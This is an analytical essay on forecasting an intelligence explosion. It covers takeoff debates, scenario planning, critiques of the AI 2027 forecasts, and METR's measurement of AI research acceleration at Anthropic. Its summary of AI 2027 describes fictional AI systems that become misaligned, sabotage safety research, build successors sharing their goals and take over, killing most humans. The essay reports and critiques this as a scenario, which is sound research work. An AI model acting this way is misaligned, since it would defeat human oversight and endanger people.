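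### When several routes lead to the same place

A forecaster can predict that Kasparov will win a chess game without predicting his moves. They can also predict a result without giving a date by arguing that many independent routes lead to it, so it doesn't matter much if one is blocked.

In 1993, Vinge listed four ways to create superhuman intelligence: computers could become superhumanly intelligent, large computer networks could "wake up" together with their users, people could become closely linked to computers, or biologists could improve the human brain. He gave the number of routes as a further reason for confidence that it would happen.

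The strength of such an argument depends on how independent the routes are. Suppose each of the four has a 50% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 94%. But Vinge noted that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware. If those three succeed or fail together, the chance falls to 75%.

The argument can hold even if a forecaster is wrong about the route to superhuman intelligence. Vinge thought that enhancing human intelligence was probably a much easier route than pure AI, and that the internet was progressing fastest and might get there first. Pure AI has since become the leading candidate, but his broader prediction could still come true because AI was also one of the routes he listed.

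However, Vinge's four routes lead to the same outcome only if that outcome is described broadly. Improving human brains through biology might mean waiting decades for a new generation to grow up. That could produce superhuman intelligence without anything like an explosion. The routes therefore support the prediction that superhuman intelligence will exist much more than the prediction that years of AI progress will happen in months.

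### A century of progress in ten years

The third way to leave out the date is to make a conditional forecast, which predicts what will follow if something happens. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give a detailed one in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They think that if AI systems can together do almost all the intellectual work of human researchers, and nobody agrees to slow down, the world will probably make as much technological progress in less than a decade as it did in the past hundred years.

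They start by comparing growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year, because the compute needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year while the compute available to run models grows 2.5-fold.

This difference has little effect while AI does little of the research. If AI does 1% as much research as people do, a 25-fold increase raises the total by only about 28% in a year. Once AI does as much as people, the same increase raises the total 13-fold.

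MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that human research effort would increase about 50-fold over a century if it kept growing at its present rate. They calculate that making the same progress in a decade would require total effort to increase about 600-fold, almost doubling every year. A tenfold increase would not be enough because research has diminishing returns.

They compare this with two scenarios for the ten years after AI catches up with human researchers.

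| | Conservative scenario | Aggressive scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train models | no growth | 2-fold a year |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.5-fold a year | 5-fold a year |
| Compute used to run models | 2-fold a year | 2.5-fold a year |
| AI research effort | 5-fold a year | 25-fold a year |
| Increase in AI research effort over ten years | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

Only the aggressive scenario includes a software feedback loop. In the simple model, the conservative scenario still produces more than three centuries of progress in ten years.

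The simple model assumes that research needs only thinking, but drug trials also take time and laboratories need equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the required increase in effort to 10,000-fold, which the conservative scenario still exceeds by a factor of a thousand. They argue that AI could learn more from old data, replace some experiments with simulations and plan the others far more carefully. They also point out that rapid progress in fields such as mathematics and computer science could make up for slow progress in medicine.

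The allowance for experiments is the weakest step, because it is a guess. If research needs thinking and experiments in nearly fixed proportions, even 10 million times as much thinking would bring little extra progress without more experiments. A decade that produced a century's worth of mathematics but no new medicines would also be very different from the past century squeezed into ten years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think it fairly likely that AI will match the best human researchers within a decade or two. Their conditional forecast doesn't assume that timing, but it still depends on when AI catches up, because research effort must keep growing afterwards. It has to grow about 2.5-fold a year for ten years to meet the 10,000-fold requirement. That is plausible if AI catches up while companies are still rapidly adding compute and improving their algorithms. If AI catches up only in 2060,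 after both have slowed down, the forecast could fail even though its stated condition had been met.

Nobody can score a conditional forecast until its condition is met, but people can check its inputs earlier. For example, if the cost of running a model of a given ability stopped falling, the case for a century of progress in a decade would weaken straight away.

### If the feedback is too weak

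A sceptic might object that the outcome depends on the same uncertain quantities as the date. If r, the returns to research effort, is just below 1, the software loop never accelerates. A forecaster who is too unsure of r to give a date therefore seems unable to predict an explosion either.

The table shows how long software would take to become about a thousand times better after full automation, according to the growth equation. The calculation assumes that compute stays fixed, β is 1 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as in Chan and colleagues' example.

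| r | Time for software to become about 1,000 times better |
|---|---|
| 1.39 | 18 months |
| 1.05 | 39 months |
| 1.00 | 45 months |
| 0.95 | 53 months |
| 0.60 | 18 years |

An r of 1.05 gives fairly similar results to an r of 0.95, but a loop with an r of 1.39 would behave very differently from one with an r of 0.60, and the published estimates don't rule out either. The objection is therefore right about the software loop, but because the estimates range so widely, not because of the exact threshold.

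Proponents can reply that some predictions don't depend on r being above 1. The conservative scenario has no software feedback loop, yet it produces a century of progress in a decade. The sudden arrival of millions of AI researchers could also cause a large burst of AI progress, even if the pace then fell.

This reply works for the prediction that technology would advance much faster, but not for the prediction that software progress would keep accelerating. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of continued acceleration at roughly even, which is as uncertain as a yes-or-no prediction can be. Predicting acceleration takes fewer inputs than predicting a date, since a forecaster can ask whether a fully automated loop would accelerate without knowing when full automation will come. But one of the remaining inputs is r, which is so uncertain that needing fewer inputs doesn't help much.

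In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky suggested that the two sides could make progress if each wrote down its view as a curve for the returns on reinvested thinking, then said which curves it thinks history has ruled out. People who estimate r are doing something similar, but so far the data fit curves on both sides of the threshold.

### Speed is not a date

Words such as "fast", "sudden" and "explosion" are also about time, so someone who calls the timing unpredictable and then predicts a sudden change may seem to contradict themselves.

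We can sometimes estimate how long an event will last without knowing when it will begin. Seismologists can't say when the next major earthquake will strike a city, but they can say that the shaking will last for seconds or minutes. Similarly, one could estimate how long an intelligence explosion would take from the time needed to train a model and the improvement each new model brings.

But nobody has measured an intelligence explosion, whereas seismologists have measured thousands of earthquakes. Vinge wrote that people would be in the post-human era "a month or two (or a day or two)" after superhuman intelligence arrived. Chalmers allowed decades for each step of his argument. These estimates differ by a factor of several thousand, so the speed of an explosion is not settled. The speed also depends partly on r, which makes the date uncertain too.

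Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* explains that AI that could take control of the world before anyone reacted would call for a very different response from AI that improved over many decades. In 1998, Vinge expected a very fast transition but hoped for a slow one, which he thought would be much safer. His worst case was a hard takeoff during an arms race, with two countries taking increasing risks in the final hours because each believed that the first to build a superintelligence would win permanently.

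It is safer to predict that one thing will speed up more than another. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that technology could develop ten times faster while people still thought, talked and learned at their usual speed. They illustrate this by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. The first Moon landing comes less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

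MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a century of technological progress in a decade to living through the past century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers might help, but elections, court cases and treaty negotiations would still take time. The prediction that institutions would struggle to keep up would hold whether a century of progress took five years or twenty.

### One project or many

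People who accept the feedback loop still disagree about what it would lead to. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) is a book that collects a long series of blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008. "Foom" is their word for a very rapid rise in an AI system's abilities.

Yudkowsky expected a single project to build an AI good enough to improve itself and, within weeks or even hours, to be far ahead of everyone else. He thought a few deep insights could make an enormous difference, just as fairly small changes to the brain had separated humans from chimpanzees.

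Hanson expected growth to spread over many firms. In his view, a capable AI needs many separate pieces of knowledge and many tools made by others. No project can produce all of these alone, and good ideas leak out or get sold. He still expected fast change. The world economy had started growing far faster twice before, after the invention of farming and after the Industrial Revolution. Hanson calculated that a third jump of similar proportions would make the economy double in between a week and a month.

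Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed mainly about how much one team could discover and keep to itself. So far, several companies have improved AI side by side, which fits Hanson's account better. But Yudkowsky's prediction concerns AI that can do the research itself, so progress made largely by human researchers is only a weak test of it.

In a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, Christiano argued that AI progress would be gradual but steep. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at improving AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that companies will already be using. AI would therefore transform the economy before superintelligence arrived. This counts as a slow takeoff under the test he proposed, but large changes would start earlier than in Yudkowsky's account because they wouldn't have to wait for one decisive system.

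The sociologist James Evans, the philosopher of technology Benjamin Bratton and the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas wrote in *Science* in March 2026 that they expect the next intelligence explosion to be a social process among many agents, human and artificial, rather than the rise of a single enormous mind. Chollet rejected the idea of an explosion because he thinks human intelligence depends on a whole civilisation, whereas they think one would happen within society.

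| Account | Where the improvement happens | How the change unfolds |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky (2008) | in one project | suddenly, in weeks or hours |
| Hanson (2008) | across many firms | as very rapid growth of the whole economy |
| Christiano (2018) | across an industry | gradually but steeply, with large effects before superintelligence |
| Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) | among many people and AI systems | as the growth of a society |

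This disagreement is a serious problem for Yudkowsky's airport example, in which he and his friend end up at the same airport whichever route the friend takes. In these accounts, the outcome depends on how AI develops. If one project gets far ahead, the future may depend on the goals of a single AI system or of the people who control it, whereas competition, trade and law may matter more if thousands of firms improve together. A forecaster who can't predict the path therefore can't predict who will hold power afterward.

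### Which predictions hold up

Two undated predictions fit all four accounts. If AI can do almost all research, and the amount of AI keeps growing severalfold each year, technology will probably advance much faster than it does now. This will put pressure on institutions that can't keep up. Both predictions hold whether the improvement comes from one project or thousands of firms, and neither requires r to be above 1.

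It is also fairly safe to predict that a much more capable opponent would win a contest, in some way that nobody can foresee. But this applies only if such a contest occurs. Yudkowsky's account leads naturally to one. In the accounts of Hanson and of Evans and colleagues, there may be many groups of people and machines, none far ahead of the rest.

Other questions are about as uncertain as the date, including whether software progress would keep accelerating by itself, whether the change would take days or decades, whether one project would dominate, and how far AI would advance before it reached a limit. Nobody can infer what goals the resulting systems would have from the feedback loop alone. A confident prediction that a single AI will suddenly take over the world is therefore unjustified even if it gives no date, because it also depends on the speed of the change, whether one project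 dominates, and the AI's goals.

The agreement between the four accounts also shows only a limited amount, because everyone in the comparison already accepts that AI can drive its own improvement. It suggests that certain consequences follow from many versions of this feedback loop. It isn't evidence that the loop will be strong, which critics such as Thorstad would dispute because they expect diminishing returns to set in early.

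## Scenarios and how far to trust them

A scenario describes one way the future could go, in enough detail for people to think about it and prepare. It is a forecast only if its writers also say how likely it is. Writing a scenario exposes assumptions because each step needs a reason. Comparing several scenarios can show that a plan would work in only one of them. The method suits an intelligence explosion because there is no earlier case to learn from, but people can easily mistake a vivid story for a likely one.

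The American strategist Herman Kahn developed scenario planning at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so he wrote out step by step how one might begin, escalate and end. In the early 1970s, Pierre Wack and his colleagues at the oil company Shell adapted the method for business. In one of their scenarios, oil-producing countries restricted supply and prices shot up, which happened in October 1973. Shell's planners had written several scenarios, mainly to make managers question the assumption that oil would stay cheap, although people often remember this one as a successful prediction.

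### Several futures or one story

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Favaro and Clark describe three alternative futures. In the first, progress stalls. They think this is unlikely because every capability they can measure has kept improving, but it could happen if more data and compute can't produce the judgement of a great researcher, or if chips and electricity run short. In the second, which they think is probably where the world is heading, AI does most of the development work while people still set its direction. A company of 100 people might then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. In the third, AI systems build their own successors. Favaro and Clark consider this plausible, but are very unsure whether such systems would keep the goals that people intended.

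These judgements are hard to check because the essay gives the three futures no dates or numerical probabilities, and almost anything that happens in the next few years would fit one of them. The futures also don't exclude one another, since compounding gains under human direction could lead to AI that builds its successors or could end in a stall.

*The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), contains five scenarios based mainly on whether automated research makes AI improve rapidly and whether one dominant actor or many competitors develop it. Each scenario has a list of assumptions and two endings.

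In the "Plateau" scenario, AI companies run short of good data, investors lose interest, and progress has largely levelled off by late 2026. The leading company then gambles on one very large training run. In one ending, the run disappoints, and cheap open models (models that anyone can download) come into everyday use. In the other, it succeeds, a rival releases a comparable open model, and a research collective breaks through that model's safeguards. Uncensored versions spread online, and hackers use them for a wave of cyberattacks. A policymaker who wanted to encourage open models could test that policy against both endings and see that the policy also needs strong defences against hackers.

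The timeline in "Plateau" has already proved wrong. In November 2026, AI's time horizon was growing faster than before, and AI companies were investing more than ever. But one failed scenario need not discredit the whole set, because CFG chose the five to be plausible and varied and did not expect all of them to happen.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a single detailed story instead. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the forecaster Eli Lifland developed it with Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it more engaging. The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They also drew on about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

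### What happens in *AI 2027*

The story follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Lifland retold the plot in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview. In 2025, AI agents are impressive but unreliable. By early 2026, AI has sped up OpenBrain's software progress by a factor of 1.5. In early 2027, OpenBrain has almost fully automated coding, and China, which is well behind, steals the company's model. AI then takes over the rest of the research and improves so fast that superintelligence arrives by the end of the year.

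Meanwhile, the AI systems become misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend. Staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging research into this problem, and an employee leaks a memo about it to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to slow down, with China only a few months behind.

In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on. Its AI builds successors that share its goals, and robots start building more robots in 2028. The United States and China agree to develop a joint AI to serve both countries, unaware that their existing systems are both misaligned. By 2030, AI controls nearly everything, and it kills almost all humans with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain spends a few months switching to a safer way of building AI. This works, though nobody could have been confident beforehand that it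 would, and leaves only the Chinese AI misaligned.

Lifland says he and his coauthors tried for a while to write a good ending with a much longer slowdown, but couldn't find political assumptions that made it realistic. They learned from the attempt that their hopeful ending works only if a few months are enough to make AI safe. Finding such a condition is a good use of a scenario, whether or not the story comes true.

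AI 2027 aims to get the main points right but had to invent many of the details. It gives the misaligned AI specific goals, for example, and Lifland, one of its authors, recalls giving that choice a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. The race ending as written therefore can't be more than about 20% likely, even if everything else in it were certain.

Choosing the most likely event for every month would not have solved this, because the resulting story would be unrealistically calm. In Lifland's example, something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month. It probably won't happen in any given month, but there is about a two in three chance that it happens at least once over three years.

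Many readers also misunderstood the title of AI 2027. Its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for superhuman AI to arrive, but they thought it would more likely than not arrive later. They added a note about this to the website in November 2025.

### The models beneath the story

Alexander wrote in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, that the research supplements turn *AI 2027* from a "cool story" into a serious contribution to the debate. The two most important supplements estimate when AI will automate coding and how soon superintelligence will follow.

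*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that could do any coding task in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company could also run 30 copies of it per human engineer on 5% of its compute.

One of their methods extrapolates METR's stricter 80% time horizon, which stood at 15 minutes in early 2025. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 working months, while Lifland put it at ten years because he thought real work is messier than METR's tasks. Their preferred method starts from the date when AI is expected to match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems, and adds time for each missing ability. Lifland's central estimates include 18 months for longer tasks, 3 months for large codebases and 6 months for working without ready-made tests. Both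 methods shorten the total because AI is expected to speed up research.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made its own estimates. Its forecasters expected research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention to slow things down.

| Forecaster | Median from time horizon | Median from RE-Bench and missing abilities | Median after considering other factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
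| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 |
| FutureSearch | – | 2032 | 2033 |

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assume that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and estimate what would follow. For each step, they guess how long human researchers would need without AI's help or more training compute. They then simulate how much sooner each step would happen as AI speeds up the work.

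| Milestone | Date in the story | Model's median date | Human-only time to the next milestone | Speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | March 2027 (assumed) | about 4 years | 5-fold |
| AI as good as the best human AI researcher, but faster | August 2027 | July 2027 | 19 years | 25-fold |
| AI vastly better than any human AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 | 95 years | 250-fold |
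| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 | – | 2,000-fold |

The human-only times add up to about 118 years, which the model compresses into 13 months. But the 95-year figure is the middle of an 80% range from 2.4 years to a million years. The model's 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence is June 2027 to after 2100. The model's central estimate is therefore a takeoff of about one year, but it rules out very little. In December 2025 the authors added a warning to both supplements that they rely substantially on intuitive judgement.

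### A curve that always reaches infinity

The most detailed criticism of the timelines model is titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a blogger who is also a computational physicist. It focuses on one curve for the time horizon, to which Jurkovic gave a 40% chance and Lifland 45%. On this curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, all the doublings together take

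4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, no matter how short it is at the start. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model still gave a median date of 2035.

The required time horizon hardly matters either. The table starts from 15 minutes, counts a working year as 2,000 hours and leaves out the model's other adjustments.

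| Time horizon needed | If every doubling takes 4.5 months | If each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 73 months | 37 months |
| A trillion years | 238 months | just under 45 months |

The second curve could still be a good approximation for a year or two, but relying on it requires strong evidence, and titotal found little. Two curves with three adjustable numbers each fitted METR's data about equally well, yet by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal also drew six curves that someone could defend with the same data. Their arrival times for the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

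The forecasters also made plain mistakes, such as publicising a graph that their model had not produced. When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic himself thought AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. The forecasters later found that their code exaggerated how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder. Halfway there, it used a speed-up of 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87. This error made the median date about nine months too early.

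Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. He accepted that the graph was misleading and that parts of the explanation were unclear, and they paid titotal $500 for finding the problems. But he defended modelling important factors despite having little data on them, and maintained that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility. He first wrote that the criticism would not change their median significantly, then edited his reply to say that it might. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* praises the critique but argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data.

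On the evidence, titotal is right that the model can't support a particular year, because its answer depends so much on a curve that the authors chose by judgement. The simulations added little, so the 2027 date deserved about as much trust as the authors' intuitions. This doesn't show that the date was too early.

### How the authors' dates moved

Lifland's revised model of May 2025 gave medians of 2029 and 2030, about two years later than before. In December, the *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced it and delayed full coding automation again, to three to five years later than in the *AI 2027* models. One major reason was that the AI Futures Project now expected AI to speed up research less before it fully automated coding.

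AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reversed direction, moving Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's earlier by a similar amount. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. This is a somewhat lower standard than a superhuman coder, so these dates are not directly comparable with the older ones.

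In its latest revision, in August 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier again. Its forecast now also uses AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their engineers. Kokotajlo estimates that engineers with AI work twice as fast as they would without it, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. This simple calculation puts the arrival of the automated coder at about May 2028.

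Extending the trends in time horizon and revenue gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the forecasters chose the inputs for all three methods and admit they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. They also remain very uncertain. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast in August, gives a 60% chance that an automated coder will exist by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035.

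### Scoring the story against events

AI Futures Project first scored its own scenario in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimates that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, with more data, the estimate was 70% to 90%. The table combines results from both reviews.

| Subject | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
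| Leading company's annual revenue rate, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Top American company's lead over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| China's distance behind the best American models, mid-2026 | about 6 months | about 7 months |
| China combines its AI projects | mid-2026 | had not happened by August 2026 |

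The overall score depends on the averaging method. In February, averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75%. The authors preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned compute, which was mostly on schedule.

The comparison also depends on what counts as the original prediction. The time horizon grew slightly faster than in a typical run of the original model that matched the story's dates, but at only 66% of the pace in the mistaken graph. The measure of how much AI speeds up research scored just 17%. In a reply on Second Thoughts, the scoring team explained that this was mostly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping when the story began.

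In the original model's version of the story, the 80% time horizon reached about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR's November figure for public models was at most 27 hours, even at a 50% success rate. METR used new and harder tasks, and companies may have better unreleased models, but progress on this measure looks well behind schedule.

People outside the project have been fairly impressed. One of the FutureSearch forecasters had found *AI 2027* far-fetched in 2025, but wrote a year later that many of its specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality. The scenario slightly overestimated the pace of progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most other forecasters had underestimated progress over a similar period.

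### Did the order hold up better than the dates?

Proponents who say that the general course is predictable but the date is not should expect the scenario's order of events to prove more accurate than its dates. So far, the main difference in accuracy has been between its predictions about technology and its predictions about politics.

Technical developments have largely followed the story's order. Unreliable agents came first, then the rapid automation of coding, and the August review calls the story's section on early 2026 "very on-point". The match is imperfect, because in 2025 AI helped much less with the rest of AI research than with coding. The technical schedule has also been fairly accurate. The August review came 16 months after publication, so at 70% to 90% of the story's pace, events would have covered 11 to 14 months of it, a delay of two to five months.

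The political sequence did worse. In the story's section on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government brings the country's AI companies together and concentrates its computing power. Nardo (2026) points out in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. The story predicted an event that has not happened, and slowing the timeline fixes that error only if the event happens later.

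Nardo found the same pattern in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that chatbots would write out their reasoning and develop into agents, and roughly how large the largest training run in 2024 would be. He was wrong that AI propaganda would surge, that AI would shift people's political views and that the internet would split into separate ideological networks. Nardo thinks this is because forecasters can extend trends in AI capabilities but have no similar trends to extend for politics and culture.

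This matters a great deal for *AI 2027*, because its ending depends on political events: a theft by China that tightens the race, a committee vote on whether to slow down, and a deal between two governments. Its authors have been worst at predicting events of this kind.

The successful technical predictions also cover only the least controversial part of the story. AI was already getting better at coding in April 2025, and someone who rejected the intelligence explosion hypothesis could have predicted further improvement. The disputed claims are that automating research will lead to superintelligence within about a year and that the resulting systems will be misaligned in the way the story describes. Scores from 2025 and 2026 provide little evidence about the speed of a takeoff that has not begun.

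### Why detail is persuasive

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares deeply about discrimination. They asked students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the feminist bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called the mistake the conjunction fallacy.

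Professional forecasters have also rated a detailed scenario as more likely than a broader one that includes it. At a conference in 1982, one group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then be suspended. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The invasion gave a reason for the suspension, which made the scenario more believable even though the added condition made it less likely.

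If a scenario has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a 35% chance. At 80% per step, the chance falls to 11%. A reader who finds each step of *AI 2027* convincing may therefore greatly overestimate the probability of the whole.

This is a serious problem because AI 2027 takes the form of a story partly for its effect on readers. Lifland says that a scenario feels more real than an abstract argument and is more compelling to read through. Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks, and titotal objects that some people have based life decisions on the scenario.

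But the 35% applies to the complete story, and other routes could lead to the same conclusion. Superintelligence could arrive in 2027 without China stealing anything, and Lifland thinks that misaligned AI in control of everything would be fatal with or without a biological weapon. Multiplying the probabilities of one story's steps is therefore a poor way to estimate how likely its ending is. You would have to add up the probabilities of all the routes to that ending, including those that nobody wrote down.

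Considering more scenarios doesn't automatically help. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who scored thousands of predictions by experts for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), also tested scenario exercises by asking experts to imagine in detail how various political futures, including the break-up of Canada, might come about. The more possibilities they imagined, the more probability they gave to each, until the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. Flexible, open-minded experts were especially susceptible, probably because they found it easier to imagine how each future could happen.

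One remedy is to give every scenario in a set a probability, including "none of these", so that the total is 100%. Neither Anthropic nor CFG does this. CFG has a good reason, because a government should prepare for some unlikely futures, but readers could still mistake five scenarios of equal length for equally likely ones.

Branching is another partial remedy. *AI 2027* has two endings, and Lifland says one worry was that a single ending would seem too confident. But the story splits only after AI has automated research, and both endings lead to superintelligence very soon afterwards. The branch represents uncertainty about politics and safety, but leaves out the possibility that progress stalls. CFG's set of scenarios covers that possibility, though it gives less month-by-month detail about an intelligence explosion.

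### Can events refute a scenario?

Critics can fairly call an undated scenario unfalsifiable. If someone predicts that AI will eventually build its own successors, no number of years without such a system can prove them wrong. The scenario may still be useful for planning, but the failure to refute it is not evidence that it is true.

*AI 2027* mostly avoids this problem because it gives numbers for specific dates. It also invites bets, and the AI Futures Project offers $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. The independent *AI 2027 Tracker* has a page for each prediction, which lists the evidence for and against it and what would change its status.

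The forecasters wrote a detailed scenario, and they now score how closely events match it and adjust its speed. This is sensible, but it also makes the scenario hard to disprove, since they can describe almost any delay as a slower pace. In August 2026 they also decided to forecast how soon AI could arrive if only technical limits held it back. That avoids having to predict politics, but if AI hasn't arrived by the forecast dates, it will be harder to tell whether the forecast was wrong or governments intervened.

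Tests that don't mention a year are less vulnerable to this. *Takeoff Forecast* estimates that a superhuman coder would speed up algorithmic progress about fivefold, and AI that matched the best human researchers about 25-fold. If a company built a superhuman coder and its algorithms then improved only slightly faster than before, that would be strong evidence against the model, whether it happened in 2027 or 2037. Undated scenarios can be tested this way too, if they specify in advance what should follow each step, how large the effect should be and how soon it should appear.

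## Whether the start would be noticed

People who can't forecast the date of an intelligence explosion could still watch for warning signs and respond when they appear. This works only if the signs are clear and come early enough to act on. The idea got its first serious test in 2026, when an outside group spent almost three months measuring how fast AI was improving inside a leading company.

### No fire alarm

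In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that no clear sign would come. He started from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three students sat together, someone reported it in only 38% of the groups. Of the students who sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10% reported it. Each student in a group apparently took the others' calm as evidence that nothing was wrong.

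Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm helps mainly because it lets people leave a building without looking foolish. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire, but everyone who hears an alarm knows that the others have heard it too. He expected that no event in AI would similarly let people act on the risk without looking foolish before general AI arrived. Researchers judge how far away an achievement is by how hard it would be with their current tools, so it can look decades away until shortly before it happens. In 1939 Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction in uranium at about 10%, three years before his own team produced one. Yudkowsky concluded that people should prepare without waiting for an alarm.

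ChatGPT came closer to being an alarm than he expected. Between surveys taken before and after its launch, AI researchers' forecast for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier. But they still disagreed by decades, and no common response followed. An intelligence explosion might be easier to notice than general AI because it is partly a matter of speed. People can measure how fast AI is improving even if they can't agree on where general AI begins.

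### What a short record can show

Ord gives a mathematical reason why measurements can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, in the sense of a growth curve with a vertical asymptote. Whether a curve has one depends on what happens as A, the quality of AI, grows without limit, but measurements cover only a limited range. Even a perfect record of AI progress up to today would fit both a curve that goes vertical next year and one that flattens out.

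Real measurements are also imprecise. If the growth exponent p is 1.1, AI progress will eventually run away, but each doubling of A raises its growth rate by only 7%. The growth rate itself doubles only after about ten doublings of A, a thousandfold improvement. Over one or two doublings, ordinary noise would hide the difference between this and steady exponential growth.

Ord's result matters less for an explosion as Chan and colleagues define it, which involves a finite amount of progress in a finite time. If a company made five years' worth of progress in six months, people could measure that without knowing what would happen next. They could therefore tell from a limited record that an explosion was under way, but not how far it would go.

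The hardest case is a modest acceleration. Epoch AI tested whether AI capabilities had accelerated by fitting several curves, including a straight line with a single bend and a quadratic, which keeps getting steeper. The two can look similar soon after progress speeds up, but they lead to very different forecasts. Suppose AI progress has just run at twice its old pace for a year. If it stays at that pace, the next three years will bring six years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the pace doubles again every year, they will bring 28 years' worth.

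### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

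The data included scores for models that Anthropic had not released. METR didn't ask to try these models itself, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, which put released and unreleased models on the same timeline.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

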